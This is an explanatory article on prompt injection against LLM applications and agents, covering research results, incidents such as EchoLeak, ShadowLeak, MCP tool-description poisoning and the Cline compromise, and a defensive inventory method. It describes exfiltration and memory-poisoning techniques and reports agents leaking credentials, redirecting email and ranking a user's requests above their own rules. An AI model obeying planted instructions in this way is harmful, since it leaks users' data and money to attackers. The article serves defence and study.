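# Prompt Injection in LLM Applications: Where the Risk Comes From, What Model Weights Change, and Defences Outside the Model

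## What prompt injection is and why models follow planted text

Prompt injection is an attack on software that relies on a large language model (LLM), the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude. An LLM generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. In a prompt injection, the attacker plants instructions in material that the developer meant the model only to read, such as a web page, an email or a CV, and the model follows them.

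An LLM application is software that sends text to a large language model and uses its output. If the model also chooses actions, usually over several steps, the application is an agent. To send an email or query a database, the model must output a tool call, a structured request that the surrounding software carries out. Tools increase the harm a planted instruction can do. A chatbot that follows one produces bad text, while an agent may make a payment or carry out an exfiltration, which means moving private data to a place the attacker can read.

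### How an application assembles a prompt

A simple case comes from David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post of December 2025 from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), where the author is a technical director. A recruitment system uses an LLM to score whether CVs meet a job's requirements. One candidate has put hidden text in a CV, telling the model to approve it for interview. The candidate has broken into nothing and has only sent in a document. Its route through the software looks roughly like this:

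1. The developer writes standing instructions, the system prompt, long before any candidate applies.
2. A recruiter types a request, for example to rate the newest applicant.
3. The application fetches the CV and extracts its text, hidden words included.
4. The application joins all of this into one string. Markers show where each part begins and which role it has: system, user or tool output.
5. A tokeniser cuts the string into tokens, short pieces of text that each have a number. The markers become tokens too.
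6. The model computes from the whole sequence which token is likely to come next, adds one, and repeats until the answer is complete.

The CV is untrusted content, meaning any text, image or file that someone other than the developer or the user may have written. It reaches the model in the same sequence as the developer's rules, and nothing in the final computation checks who wrote which part. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes the ranking developers intend, in which system prompts outrank user messages, and tool output should inform the answer but should never be treated as instructions. Training teaches a model to follow this ranking, but no separate component enforces it.

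### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaking

In a direct prompt injection, the planted instructions arrive in the user's own message, while in an indirect one they arrive in content that the application fetches while working, such as the CV. The user may not be the attacker even in a direct injection, since people can paste in text that an attacker wrote for them.

Jailbreaking and prompt injection are different problems, though their techniques overlap. A jailbreaker is usually a user who wants the model to break its provider's rules, for example by explaining how to make a drug. In prompt injection, the model follows instructions from a source it shouldn't obey, and the instructions themselves may be harmless. *Can LLMs Separate Instructions from Data?* (Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2024) shows this with a simulated email client. The model, a version of Microsoft's Phi-3,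 had instructions to summarise some emails and to obey no request inside them. One email, from a colleague planning a team event, asked the recipient to confirm receipt, and the model used the email tool to send the confirmation. There was no attacker, and a model trained to refuse harmful requests would have had no reason to refuse this one. Ye and colleagues count a jailbreak as prompt injection only when the user's text imitates a more privileged role, which seems a workable distinction.

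Researchers compare attacks by attack success rate, the share of either attempts or scenarios in which the attacker reaches the goal. A reported rate is hard to interpret without knowing which of the two it measures. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's results for indirect injection in coding work against Claude Opus 4.5, since replaced by newer models. The success rate was 4.7% with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If each attempt had independently had a 4.7% chance of success, the rate would have reached about 99% after a hundred, so some scenarios were evidently much harder to attack than others. These attacks were adaptive, meaning that the attacker revises the attempt in response to the defence or to earlier failures, whereas a static benchmark replays a fixed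 list of attacks.

The attacker's access to the model also matters. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, or weights, so anyone can download and run it. The provider of a closed model keeps the weights and lets others use the model through a hosted service. An attacker who has the weights can develop a white-box attack, which uses the model's internal computations. A black-box attack relies on sending inputs and reading outputs. The job candidate can submit only one document and can't see the score, which is less access than either kind of attacker has.

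### From GPT-3 to agents

The security company Preamble found the weakness in GPT-3, OpenAI's text generator at the time, and reported it privately to OpenAI on 3 May 2022. According to Preamble's *5 Years of Defending AI and the Vulnerability Class*, the company first called it "command injection" and chose not to share its methods. Others also found the weakness, and Riley Goodside posted examples on Twitter on 11 September. The next day, Willison (2022) proposed the name now in use, "prompt injection", in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*. Preamble published *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022) on 22 September. *Exploring Prompt Injection Attacks* (Selvi, 2022), an outside account, confirms the order of events.

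All of this concerned direct injection. Indirect injection entered the research literature in 2023, when security researchers pointed out that an attacker without access to an application can still attack it by placing text where it is likely to retrieve it. They demonstrated the attack on Bing's chat, which then ran on GPT-4.

### Why the cure for SQL injection does not carry over

Willison named the attack after SQL injection, which security engineers have known about for nearly thirty years. SQL is the language programs use to query databases. A vulnerable program builds its query by inserting a user's input, such as a username, directly into a line of SQL. An attacker can then enter a username that contains SQL commands, and the database runs them.

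Parameterised queries prevent this. The program sends the query with a placeholder where the username belongs and supplies the username separately. The structure of the query is already fixed when the username arrives, so the database can only treat the username as a value, whatever it contains.

Willison hoped for the same separation in LLMs, with one parameter for instructions and others for data. A reader pointed out that one GPT-3 model already had separate "instruction" and "input" fields, and that attacks in the input field still worked. By April 2023 Willison had added a note that the idea looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, on the current architecture. Separate fields achieve little if the model can't reliably treat their contents differently.

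Narisetty and colleagues group prompt injection with SQL injection, buffer overflows and cross-site scripting, because all four confuse data with commands. Engineers found structural fixes for the older three after better recognition of malicious input had not been enough. A parser can use SQL's grammar to tell a command from a value, but natural language has no equivalent. Whether "Please confirm receipt" is an instruction or a line from somebody else's correspondence depends on who is addressing whom, which the words alone don't show.

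David C considers the SQL comparison dangerous because it leads experienced web developers to expect a complete fix. A better model, in David C's view, is the confused deputy, a privileged program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into misusing its access. The candidate, for example, gets the recruitment system to put them forward for interview, which they could not do themselves. Developers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but David C argues that no repair removes the risk from an LLM, and so calls it an "inherently confusable deputy". If software acts on the model's tool calls, developers should therefore assume that the worst case is as bad as giving the attacker those tools directly. If the system cannot tolerate the risk that remains after mitigation, an LLM may be the wrong component for it.

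### What experiments show about the cause

Zverev and colleagues turned the complaint about data and instructions into something measurable. Their separation score for a model *g* is

sep(*g*) = E[ D( *g*(*s*, *x* + *d*), *g*(*s* + *x*, *d*) ) ]

Here *s* is the task, *d* the data, and *x* a probe, a small extra task. The first term inside D is the model's output distribution when the probe is in the data, and the second is the distribution when the probe is in the instructions. D measures how much the two differ, and E averages over many cases. A model that just joined its inputs into one text would score zero, because moving the probe would not change its output distribution.

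Nobody can compute this over every possible output, so the researchers checked for words that show the model has answered the probe. In one case, the task is to classify the sentiment of a paragraph about a failed product launch, and the probe asks for the name of a group of crows, so the word is "murder". The practical score is the share of cases in which the word is absent when the probe is data, counting only cases in which it appears when the probe is an instruction. Utility is the share of probes the model answers when they are instructions. The test set has 9,160 cases. The researchers ran nine models with a plain prompt, then with the best of several prompt templates, and, where they had the weights, after fine-tuning (further training) for separation.

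| Model | Separation, % (plain / best template / fine-tuned) | Utility, % (plain / best template / fine-tuned) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 20.8 / 95.3 / – | 83.3 / 96.6 / – |
| Llama-3 (8B) | 30.8 / 49.8 / 98.4 | 86.0 / 74.0 / 51.6 |
| Llama-2 (7B) | 44.3 / 62.6 / 93.3 | 83.3 / 59.7 / 16.5 |
| Average of the seven open-weight models | 37.5 / 52.6 / 95.5 | 67.8 / 62.3 / 50.0 |

Fine-tuning made models better at separating instructions from data but less useful. Greater size did not improve separation either. With the plain prompt, GPT-3.5 scored 56.6%, well above GPT-4, and the researchers conjecture that scaling alone will not solve the problem. GPT-4 with a good template was an exception to the trade-off, since its separation and usefulness scores both rose. However, GPT-4 had helped to write the test cases, and it still answered hundreds of probes that it should have ignored. The models are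 several generations old, so the absolute numbers are a poor guide to current ones. The plain-prompt scores may also understate the models' ability to separate instructions from data, because the test put the data in the user's message and developers train models to do what users ask.

A model may follow planted text because its internal state fails to register where the text came from, or because it registers the source correctly but this doesn't affect the answer. The output alone can't show which happened. To distinguish the two, Ye and colleagues took ordinary web text, wrapped identical passages in the markers for five roles (system, user, the model's own reasoning, its answers, and tool output), and trained a simple classifier to identify the role from the model's internal activations. Because the words were the same for every role, the classifier could learn only the effect of the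 markers.

They then applied it to text whose style didn't match its markers, and found that style had the stronger effect. Across four models and 200 real conversations, passages written in the style of a user's message but placed inside tool-output markers registered as user text with a probability of 76% to 88%, and as tool output at most 20% of the time.

Attacks also succeeded more often when the planted command registered more strongly as user text. Ye and colleagues ran 1,000 attempts to make an agent upload a secret file while it summarised a web page, changing only the framing around the malicious command. The success rate rose from 2% where the command registered least as user text to 70% where it registered most. This is a correlation, and the framing might also sway the model in some other way, although the link held when the researchers controlled for the role that the framing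 claimed. An experiment with a different attack, which imitated the model's own reasoning, gives better evidence of cause. Rewriting the same argument in another style cut the attack's success rate from 61% to 10%.

The internal measurements cover models of 20 to 120 billion parameters and may not hold unchanged for the largest models. Still, they offer a possible explanation for why models with near-perfect scores on known attacks fail against new ones. Ye and colleagues think these models have memorised what attacks look like but still cannot tell whose text they are processing. If so, training against injection will continue to help most with attacks that developers have already seen.

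### Whether the flaw is permanent

David C thinks it quite possible that developers will never be able to mitigate prompt injection as fully as they can SQL injection. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), about the company's browser agent, calls the problem "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and likens it to scams and social engineering, though OpenAI expects the risk to keep falling. These are informed judgements, and David C's is based on how current models happen to work.

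*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) argues that prompt injection would remain a problem even if a model could perfectly separate data from instructions. Suppose an email requests a travel refund and says that the head of department has approved it. The email need not contain any instruction to the model. The approval may be false, but an agent that ignores everything in emails will also ignore real approvals.

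Their theorem concerns two situations in which an agent sees exactly the same evidence. An action is appropriate in the first but not in the second, where an attacker has produced the evidence. If the agent acts on that evidence with probability *p*, it wrongly acts under attack with probability *p* and wrongly refuses in the honest case with probability 1 − *p*. These two probabilities add up to one, so at least one of them is a half or more. An agent that always responds the same way gets one of the two situations wrong every time.

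The proof is short and depends almost entirely on the assumption that such look-alike situations exist. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian say that the theorem does not show this for every deployment, and that verification can remove the ambiguity. If the application can check the approval in the finance department's own records, it no longer has the same evidence for the genuine email and the forged one.

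In the main experiment, an automated attacker revised its emails over up to 45 tries per scenario and got an email assistant to send unauthorised messages in 96.7% of 150 scenarios, compared with 0.67% for unrevised emails. However, the assistant's standing instructions told it to send messages directly when it judged sending appropriate, which ruled out the simplest check, asking the user for approval. In a separate test with no attacker, GPT-5.2 treated permission for one request as permission for another in the same email thread in 65% of scenarios. An explicit rule that outside messages needed approval reduced this to 12%, and to zero for two other models.

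Work on model architecture gives the best reason to doubt that the flaw is permanent. A model first turns each token into an embedding, which is a list of numbers. *ASIDE* (2025) describes a change that rotates the embeddings of data tokens by 90 degrees, so that a word in a CV enters the model in a different form from the same word in the developer's instructions. Across several Llama, Qwen and Mistral models, this separated instructions from data much better than the ordinary design, with no loss of utility. It also lowered attack success on benchmarks for direct and indirect injection, without any safety training. The lack of a distinction between data and instructions therefore comes from the standard design, which can be changed.

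It is unclear how far this goes, because the work covers only single exchanges, whereas an agent runs through many steps. Low attack success on benchmarks can also overstate how well a defence works. Narisetty and colleagues cite twelve published defences, most of which had reported near-zero attack success, and adaptive attackers got past most of them more than 90% of the time. Even complete success would not solve the refund email case. The problem of how models represent their input therefore looks fixable, perhaps within a few model generations, but the problem of claims nobody can check will remain, as it has for human clerks. Someone securing an application today has to contain both, chiefly with policy checks, which are ordinary code outside the model that allows or blocks a tool call by fixed rules.

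OWASP, the software security nonprofit that publishes the best-known ranking of such risks, has come to much the same position. It kept prompt injection in first place in its 2026 Top 10 for LLM Applications, and it advises developers to assume that attackers will eventually get past the model's instruction boundary and to limit what the model may do and what its outputs can reach. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, the attack would not have made the top ten on recorded incidents alone. OWASP's explanation is that teams fight it hard, so few clean cases reach public databases. That may be right, but recorded incidents would also be few if most attackers had not yet tried it. The ranking is better supported for excessive agency, which means giving a model more functions, permissions or autonomy than its job requires.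 It rose from sixth place to third, and in the release from OWASP (2026) Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity calls it the risk on which expert judgement and the incident record agree most clearly.

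## Listing what an application reads and what it can do

OWASP advises limiting what the model may do and what its outputs can reach, which is hard to do without a list of both. Securing an LLM application therefore starts with a two-column inventory, with every channel by which text reaches the model in the first column and everything the model's output can trigger in the second. Because the model processes all its input as one sequence, text from any channel may influence anything in the second column, whatever the developer meant the channel for.

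### How to draw up the inventory

Design documents record what developers intended, so a running copy of the application is a better place to start. Carry out a few ordinary tasks and save the complete text that goes to the model, including the parts users never see. Then trace each passage to the people who could have written it. The usual channels are these:

| Channel into the model | Who may have written the text |
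|---|---|
| User messages | The user, or someone whose text the user pasted in |
| Retrieved documents | Anyone who can add or edit a file in the collection the application searches |
| Web pages | The site's operator, and anyone who can post there |
| Email and attachments | Anyone who knows the address |
| Tool results | Whoever supplied the data behind the tool |
| Tool descriptions | The tool's maintainer, who may change them after approval |
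| Stored memory | Whoever wrote anything the application read earlier |
| Configuration files | Anyone who contributes files to the project |
| Other agents | Everyone whose text those agents have read |

For the second column, log every tool call, network connection and changed file during the same tasks. Keep logging after the answer appears, because the program that displays it may act too. The code and the permission settings will show which other effects are possible. For each kind of effect, a different detail matters:

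- tool calls: whose permissions the tool uses, and which arguments the model chooses
- code execution: which files, passwords and networks the code can reach
- database writes: who, or which program, will read the record later
- outgoing messages: which recipients are possible
- links and images: whether the user's browser or mail program loads them by itself, and from which sites

Some entries belong in both columns. Fetching a web page brings text in, but the request also sends data out. *Agentic AI and Security* (2025), a practitioner's guide, gives the example of an image whose web address has private data added to the end. The request looks like one for a picture, but whoever runs the server can read the data in its log. Model output used in a database query can also carry an SQL injection.

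It is also worth noting whether text arrives without the user doing anything, and whether it stays.

### Email as the way in, an image as the way out

In EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the text arrived by itself and so did the theft. Copilot answers employees' questions after searching their organisation's own material. According to the discoverers' report, by Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, this material includes the user's mailbox, stored files, internal sites and Teams chats. Only employees can use Copilot, but anyone can send an employee an email. The attack went as follows:

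1. The attacker emailed an employee. The planted instructions looked like requests to the human recipient, and Microsoft's injection classifier let them through.
2. The employee later asked Copilot a question, and its search returned the email along with internal material.
3. The model followed the email and put sensitive text from its context into the web address of an image.
4. The employee's browser loaded the image automatically. The request went to a Microsoft service on the page's list of permitted sites, and that service passed it on to the attacker's server.

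The attacker needed only an email address and a question that would make the search return the email. Anything in the model's context could leak, including the chat history and the files Copilot had fetched. Ravia knew of no administrator setting or user behaviour that would have prevented it. The case study *EchoLeak* (2025) reports that the attack got past the classifier, the list of permitted sites and a filter that removes outside links.

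Aim Labs, which discovered the flaw, reported it to Microsoft in January 2025, and Microsoft finished its patch in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. Customers did not have to install anything. Microsoft's advisory lists the flaw as CVE-2025-32711, its number in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* reports no evidence of malicious use. Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026).

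The same paper describes ShadowLeak, a similar attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research agent when a user had connected it to Gmail and the web. A crafted email led the agent to collect private data from the inbox and visit an address that carried the data out. The researchers reported that the attack succeeded in all their repeated controlled tests. The request came from the provider's servers, so the user's browser and the employer's network monitoring might have no trace of it. When a provider runs the agent, an employer's own network logs are therefore not enough to complete the second column.

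### Tool descriptions and the Model Context Protocol

Copilot's search, filters and display all came from Microsoft. Many other agents get their tools from several suppliers through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting LLM applications to outside tools and data. A program that offers tools through MCP is called an MCP server. It may be a small script on the user's computer or a large online service.

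1. A user or administrator adds the server to the application.
2. The server sends a list of its tools. Each has a name, a description in ordinary language and a specification of the arguments it takes.
3. The application puts these descriptions into the model's context.
4. The model picks a tool and outputs a tool call, which the application forwards to the server.
5. The server sends back a result, which also goes into the context.

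TechRepublic's *Microsoft Flags MCP Tool Descriptions as Hidden AI Agent Attack Path* explains that the MCP specification lets a model find and call tools automatically. The server's maintainer can therefore put text in front of the model through both a tool's description and its result, and the model receives the description before anyone has used the tool.

MCP works like a plug-in system, so a user can combine one company's email tool with another's database and a hobbyist's calculator. Probably nobody has reviewed the three together, even if somebody has reviewed each one. The combination matters because all the tools' descriptions end up in the same context.

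Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (1 April 2025) demonstrated an attack on Cursor, a coding agent. The researchers built a server with a tool that supposedly added two numbers, and hid instructions in the tool's description. The attack required the user to connect the server and approve the tool call. Cursor's agent read a private login key and a settings file that can contain passwords for other MCP servers, then passed both to the malicious server as an extra argument. The approval box showed the tool's name but not the full argument, so the user approved the transfer without seeing it.

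A second experiment also connected a trusted email tool. The malicious server's description was written as an explanation of how the email tool worked, and the agent sent every email to the attacker, even when the user had named a different recipient. The agent never had to call the malicious tool. Someone reviewing only the log of tool calls would have seen a trusted tool sending email.

Invariant Labs also warned that a server can change its tool descriptions after the user has approved them. It recommended that makers of MCP applications show users the full description, keep each tool at its approved version by comparing checksums (short codes that change if the text does), and control the flow of data between servers. The first two are also simple checks for anyone drawing up an inventory.

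Microsoft (2026) applied the warning to business software. In its example, a finance team's agent can use the company's vendor list, its email and an outside service that checks bank details. The head of the team responsible approves the outside service without a security review. A developer at the service later changes the tool's hidden description. When an analyst then asks a routine question, the agent attaches a summary of thirty unpaid invoices to its next call. Every step is within the agent's permissions, and Microsoft attributes the flaw to the trust between the systems. The Hacker News (2026) points out that the example is an illustration with no named victim. Microsoft says it observed such techniques against enterprise agents in 2026, but gives no details of any affected organisation.

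### A public bug report that led to a software release

The Cline incident, which had victims, involved a coding assistant that developers can install from npm, a public collection of software packages. On 21 December 2025, Cline's makers added an automated job that used Claude to sort new issues, the bug reports and requests that people post on GitHub. According to Cline's post-mortem, any GitHub user could start the job by opening an issue, and Claude could run shell commands on the machine that handled it. A stranger could therefore use an issue's title to send instructions to a model that could execute code.

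The security researcher Adnan Khan found the flaw and alerted Cline on 1 January 2026. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, an outside investigation, concludes that the attacker found Khan's test material before Khan chose to publish it. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680*, the attacker then "reportedly" combined the prompt injection with tampering in a cache, a store of files that GitHub's automated jobs reuse, and so obtained credentials for publishing Cline's software.

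On 17 February someone used a still-valid npm credential to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program, which also installed OpenClaw, a separate AI agent that users had not asked for. The release stayed up for about eight hours, according to SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised*. *Clinejection*, on the wiki AI Agent Knowledge Base, puts the number of affected machines at about 4,000, though this figure is rough. Cline withdrew the release and cancelled the credential that day. Cline reported that no malicious code had reached users and nobody had taken user data, but someone with the same access could have published something much more harmful than OpenClaw.

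The sorting job had no permission to change Cline's source code, so an inventory that recorded only this permission would have made the job look fairly safe. The inventory needed to record that the job could run code, and what that code could reach from the machine it ran on.

### Browser agents and the July 2026 attacks

*AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports that four research teams published attacks on AI agents within about ten days in July 2026. One attack targeted Claude for Chrome, an extension that lets Anthropic's model act in the user's browser. The company Manifold Security found that another extension could start tasks in it by faking a user's click. The browser marks such clicks as artificial, but Claude for Chrome did not check the mark, according to TechRadar.

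The attack worked only if the user had also installed a malicious extension that could run scripts on Claude's website. That extension could start any of nine built-in tasks, such as reading the user's Gmail, opening a Google Doc or checking the calendar. The Hacker News (2026) notes that an approval box still appeared by default, but users could switch to a mode in which Claude acts without asking. Manifold rated the flaw 7.7 out of 10 with the box and 9.6 without it.

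In May, after an earlier flaw, Anthropic had already stopped other extensions from sending Claude arbitrary instructions and restricted them to the fixed tasks. Malwarebytes' *Claude for Chrome flaw could let rogue extensions access your Gmail* (2026) observes that this limited the requests an extension could make without limiting which extensions could make them. On 7 July, Manifold confirmed that the attack still worked on the current version. Rejecting artificial clicks would fix the flaw directly. Until then, users could switch the approval box back on and remove extensions they didn't trust.

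The model carried out a legitimate built-in task, and the deception was about who had requested it, so this is not strictly prompt injection. The inventory should still cover it by recording who can start the application as well as who can write what it reads. Ofonagoro (2026), in *BragJack Shows How Malicious Extensions Can Hijack AI Browser Agents*, reported in September that malicious extensions could manipulate agents in Chrome, Edge, Comet and Opera Neon too.

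Ordinary web pages are a more direct route into a browser agent. Since 1995, browsers have enforced the same-origin policy, which stops one website from reading another's data. An agent that works across the user's open sites can read both, so an instruction planted on one page can lead it to read data from another. *The Same-Origin Policy Is Only as Strong as Your Browser Agent* (Darinor, 2026) reports that University of Washington researchers tested seven browsers with built-in agents, and in four of them an injection on one page could reach another site's data. *Yet another research breaks the hype bubble for AI browsers* (Priyadarshini, 2026) covered the study on 3 July. Darinor concludes that the policy is now only as strong as the agent's resistance to injection. That is fair for those four browsers, but the other three are evidence that browser makers can avoid the problem.

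### Memory and configuration files

Planted text usually loses its influence when the conversation ends, but it can last much longer if the application saves notes for later. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* describes hidden text on a web page becoming a "fact" that an agent relies on weeks later in an unrelated task.

Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026* (2026) describes a test of this on the agent OpenClaw. A user with no special privileges sent the agent a series of ordinary messages on Discord, a chat service, and the agent saved notes from them. Eventually it gave that user's requests priority over its own rules and ran a fake update, which gave the user control of the machine. It had refused the same command before the notes built up. The agent would therefore have appeared safe in a test that started with an empty memory.

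Ordinary businesses already use a milder version to improve their standing in an AI assistant's recommendations. Microsoft found 50 cases from 31 companies, according to Check Point Research. In these cases, a link offering to summarise a page with AI also saved an instruction for the assistant to treat the company as a trusted source.

Coding agents have a similar channel in the configuration files they load when a developer opens a project. Check Point Research found that a settings file in a project could make Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, run an attacker's command before the developer had seen the file. A second flaw let an attacker redirect the developer's session through another server and capture access keys. The developer only had to open a project where the attacker had placed the file, for example through a proposed code change. Both flaws (CVE-2025-59536 and CVE-2026-21852)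 now have patches, but other coding agents also load project files automatically. An inventory should count such a file as an input and, if its settings can start programs, as a way to run code.

### What is known of attacks in the wild

Researchers have found many planted instructions on the open web and very few confirmed victims. For the largest count, *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026), researchers searched 1.2 billion web addresses for 3,963 typical phrases, then checked the matches by hand to exclude text such as tutorials about prompt injection. This left about 12,000 injections on 9,676 pages, or roughly one page in 124,000. Searches of two other databases brought the total to about 15,300. The true number is probably higher, because the search would have missed injections in less typical wording.

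Site operators themselves wrote 81% of the injections in the main sample, often to detect AI systems or keep them from using the site's content, so most of these were not attacks in the usual sense. Only 1.8% were in comments and other user posts. About 70% of all the injections were in parts of a page that a browser does not display. Whether they reach the model depends on how the application turns the page into text.

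Khodayari and colleagues also ran 5,200 trials to test whether 13 models would follow the instructions when asked to summarise web pages. Smaller models followed them most often, in up to 8% of trials, when they received the page as plain text. When the input preserved the page's structure, the rate was between 0.2% and 1.1%. The instructions were mostly crude and recycled, so these low rates are little evidence of how often an attacker who adapts to a particular application would succeed.

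Criminals have also begun to plant instructions. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, Mascellino (2026) reported on 6 July 2026 that Zscaler had documented two live campaigns. One used fake software documentation containing hidden instructions for AI agents to buy a $3 licence. The other imitated DeBank, a cryptocurrency tracking service, and told models to treat the fake site as the real one.

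Zscaler tried both on agents built with 26 different models, in a sandbox with no real money. Four models made the payment: two versions of Llama, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Zscaler gave the agent no spending limit in order to measure the worst case. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each accepted the fake DeBank site in one set-up, but no model accepted it when it also had the genuine site for comparison. These figures are counts of models rather than attempts, so they don't show how often any one model would fail.

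Zscaler describes the results as "measurable real-world impact", which goes further than its evidence. SC Media reports that the attacker's cryptocurrency wallet had received payments, but none for the amount the site requested. The site also asked human visitors for money, so even a matching payment would not have proved that an agent was tricked into paying. OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident monitor, repeats the mistake by stating that the campaigns caused financial losses.

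Check Point Research's figures come from the prompts its security products inspect. Detections of long malicious prompts rose about fivefold between March and May 2026, to nearly 1% of what it observed in May, while detections of short ones stayed roughly level. Long prompts are more typical of agents that read web pages and documents, so the company infers that indirect injection is becoming a practical threat. That is plausible, but the figures count only flagged text. They don't show how many detections were false alarms or whether any model would have followed the text.

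Of the incidents described here, only Cline's combines a real attacker, a model that reportedly followed the planted text, and unwanted consequences for outsiders. This is weak evidence that such attacks are rare, because ShadowLeak could have been exploited without leaving a trace on the victim's side, and a company that finds such a leak may not announce it.

### A worked example: the customer-support assistant

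Consider an online shop whose support assistant answers customers by email. It reads their messages, opens attachments and follows links to web pages. It can look up orders and the notes that staff keep about customers, and it can send email, fetch links and issue refunds. Staff can follow its work on an internal web page, which displays its replies with their links and images. Its inventory looks like this:

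| Column | Entry | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Reads | Developer's instructions and tool descriptions | Written by the shop's developers and suppliers; trusted while somebody reviews every change |
| Reads | Customer emails | Anyone can write them, including the sender's name and any quoted earlier messages |
| Reads | Attachments | Anyone can write them; they may hold text inside images or text too faint to see |
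| Reads | Linked web pages | Whoever runs the page controls it and can change it between visits |
| Reads | Order records | The shop creates them, but customers fill in names, addresses and delivery instructions |
| Reads | Staff notes | Employees write them, sometimes by pasting in a customer's words |
| Can set off | Order and note lookups | They change nothing, but bring private data into the model's context |
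| Can set off | Sending email | It can carry anything in the context to any address the tool accepts |
| Can set off | Fetching links | The web address itself can carry data to whoever runs the site |
| Can set off | Refunds | They move money; note who sets the amount and the destination |
| Can set off | Display on the staff page | An employee's browser may load images from outside sites |

One ordinary request can involve nearly every row. A customer writes that a parcel arrived broken, attaches a photo and links to the delivery company's page. The assistant reads all three, checks the order and the staff notes, refunds the customer and sends a reply. During this task, text from a stranger is in the same context as private records, and the assistant can send messages and money out of the shop. Willison calls the combination of private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out the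 "lethal trifecta".

The lookups determine how much data an attacker could steal by planting an instruction that uses the email tool. If the order lookup accepts any order number, the attacker could get every customer's orders. Restricting it to the sender's own orders would expose much less. The lookups are easy to rate wrongly because they are harmless on their own, since they change nothing and only the assistant receives the result.

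### What inventories commonly leave out

People who draw up an inventory tend to trust internal systems too readily. *Agentic AI and Security* describes a demonstration in which a company's internal issue tracker, Jira, automatically received support tickets from the public. An attacker planted text in a ticket, and when an employee later used an LLM to look through the tracker, the text led the model to find secret access tokens and post them in a public comment on the ticket. In an inventory, both the tracker and the comment would have looked internal, even though outsiders could write to the tracker and read the comment.

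To find this kind of path, a tester can submit an unusual but innocent sentence through every public form and address, then search for it in the text that reaches the model. For the support assistant, the sentence could go in an order's delivery instructions. If it turns up in a later lookup, the order records contain untrusted content.

Other omissions have their own signs:

| What the inventory leaves out | How the omission shows itself |
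|---|---|
| Images and links that load by themselves | Requests to unfamiliar sites at times when the log has no tool call |
| Requests from a provider's servers | An agent reports visiting pages that the organisation's own network log doesn't contain |
| Text that people can't see | The text taken from a page or attachment is longer than what appears on screen |
| Tool descriptions that change | The current description differs from the copy saved at approval |
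| Stored memory | In a new conversation, the model relies on a claim found nowhere in the current input |
| Other ways to start the application | The log contains tasks that no user remembers requesting |
| Credentials within reach | A command run where the agent runs can read passwords or keys that the task doesn't need |

Credentials also end up in files that people may not think of as part of the application. Claude Code's local settings file records the commands a developer has approved, and those commands sometimes contain passwords or access keys. Check Point Research found that 428 of about 46,500 published software packages included this file by accident. About one in thirteen of those files contained working credentials.

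An inventory goes out of date whenever somebody connects a new tool, edits a tool description or feeds another source into an internal system. Microsoft's advice for MCP servers is to keep a list of approved publishers, name an owner for every outside server before it goes into use, and review a changed tool description as carefully as a change to the system prompt. The shop that runs the support assistant could review changes to its order form in the same way, because a new free-text field for gift messages adds a channel into the model even if nobody has changed the assistant.

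## Finding and removing dangerous combinations of access

The support assistant's order lookup is harmless on its own but dangerous in an application that also reads strangers' emails and can send email. The next step after the inventory is to find such combinations and break them up. Willison, Meta and the NCSC have each proposed a short rule for this, and the rules differ in the harms they cover.

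### Why reviewing tools one by one is not enough

*When Safe Skills Collide* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a tool-by-tool review can miss. The study examined skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts that users add to an agent, from a public registry called ClawHub. A scanner listed what each skill could do, such as read files or send data over the network, and checked the list against ten forbidden combinations. Of 1,520 skills, 651 passed. Because an agent can use everything its user has installed, the researchers then pooled the capabilities of every possible pair of the 651. The scanner flagged 22% of the 211,575 pairs.

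Most of these were false alarms. A human reviewer, who could see two models' assessments, checked a sample of 200 flagged combinations. The researchers estimate from this sample that about 18% of the flagged combinations, and roughly 4% of all pairs, are real risks. Even at that rate, ten skills picked at random from the 651 would contain nearly two risky pairs on average, because ten skills make 45 pairs.

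Dangerous combinations can also span several MCP servers. *Parasites in the Toolchain* (2025) found that 370 of 1,360 servers had at least one tool that could form part of a data theft, although most servers offered only tools with a single capability. Someone reviewing one server at a time would often see only part of the attack route.

A dangerous combination of access makes an attack possible, but the model still has to comply. Wang and colleagues directly asked models to download a program and run it, as malware installers do. Claude Haiku 4.5 began to do so in all 39 trials, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused. In another test, compliance was highest with no skills installed, so a review also has to cover an agent's built-in tools.

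### The lethal trifecta

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) names three things that are dangerous in combination: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. An attacker needs all three to steal data, so removing any one prevents the theft, however the attacker words the instruction. Willison distrusts products advertised as catching 95% of attacks, because an attacker can keep trying until one succeeds.

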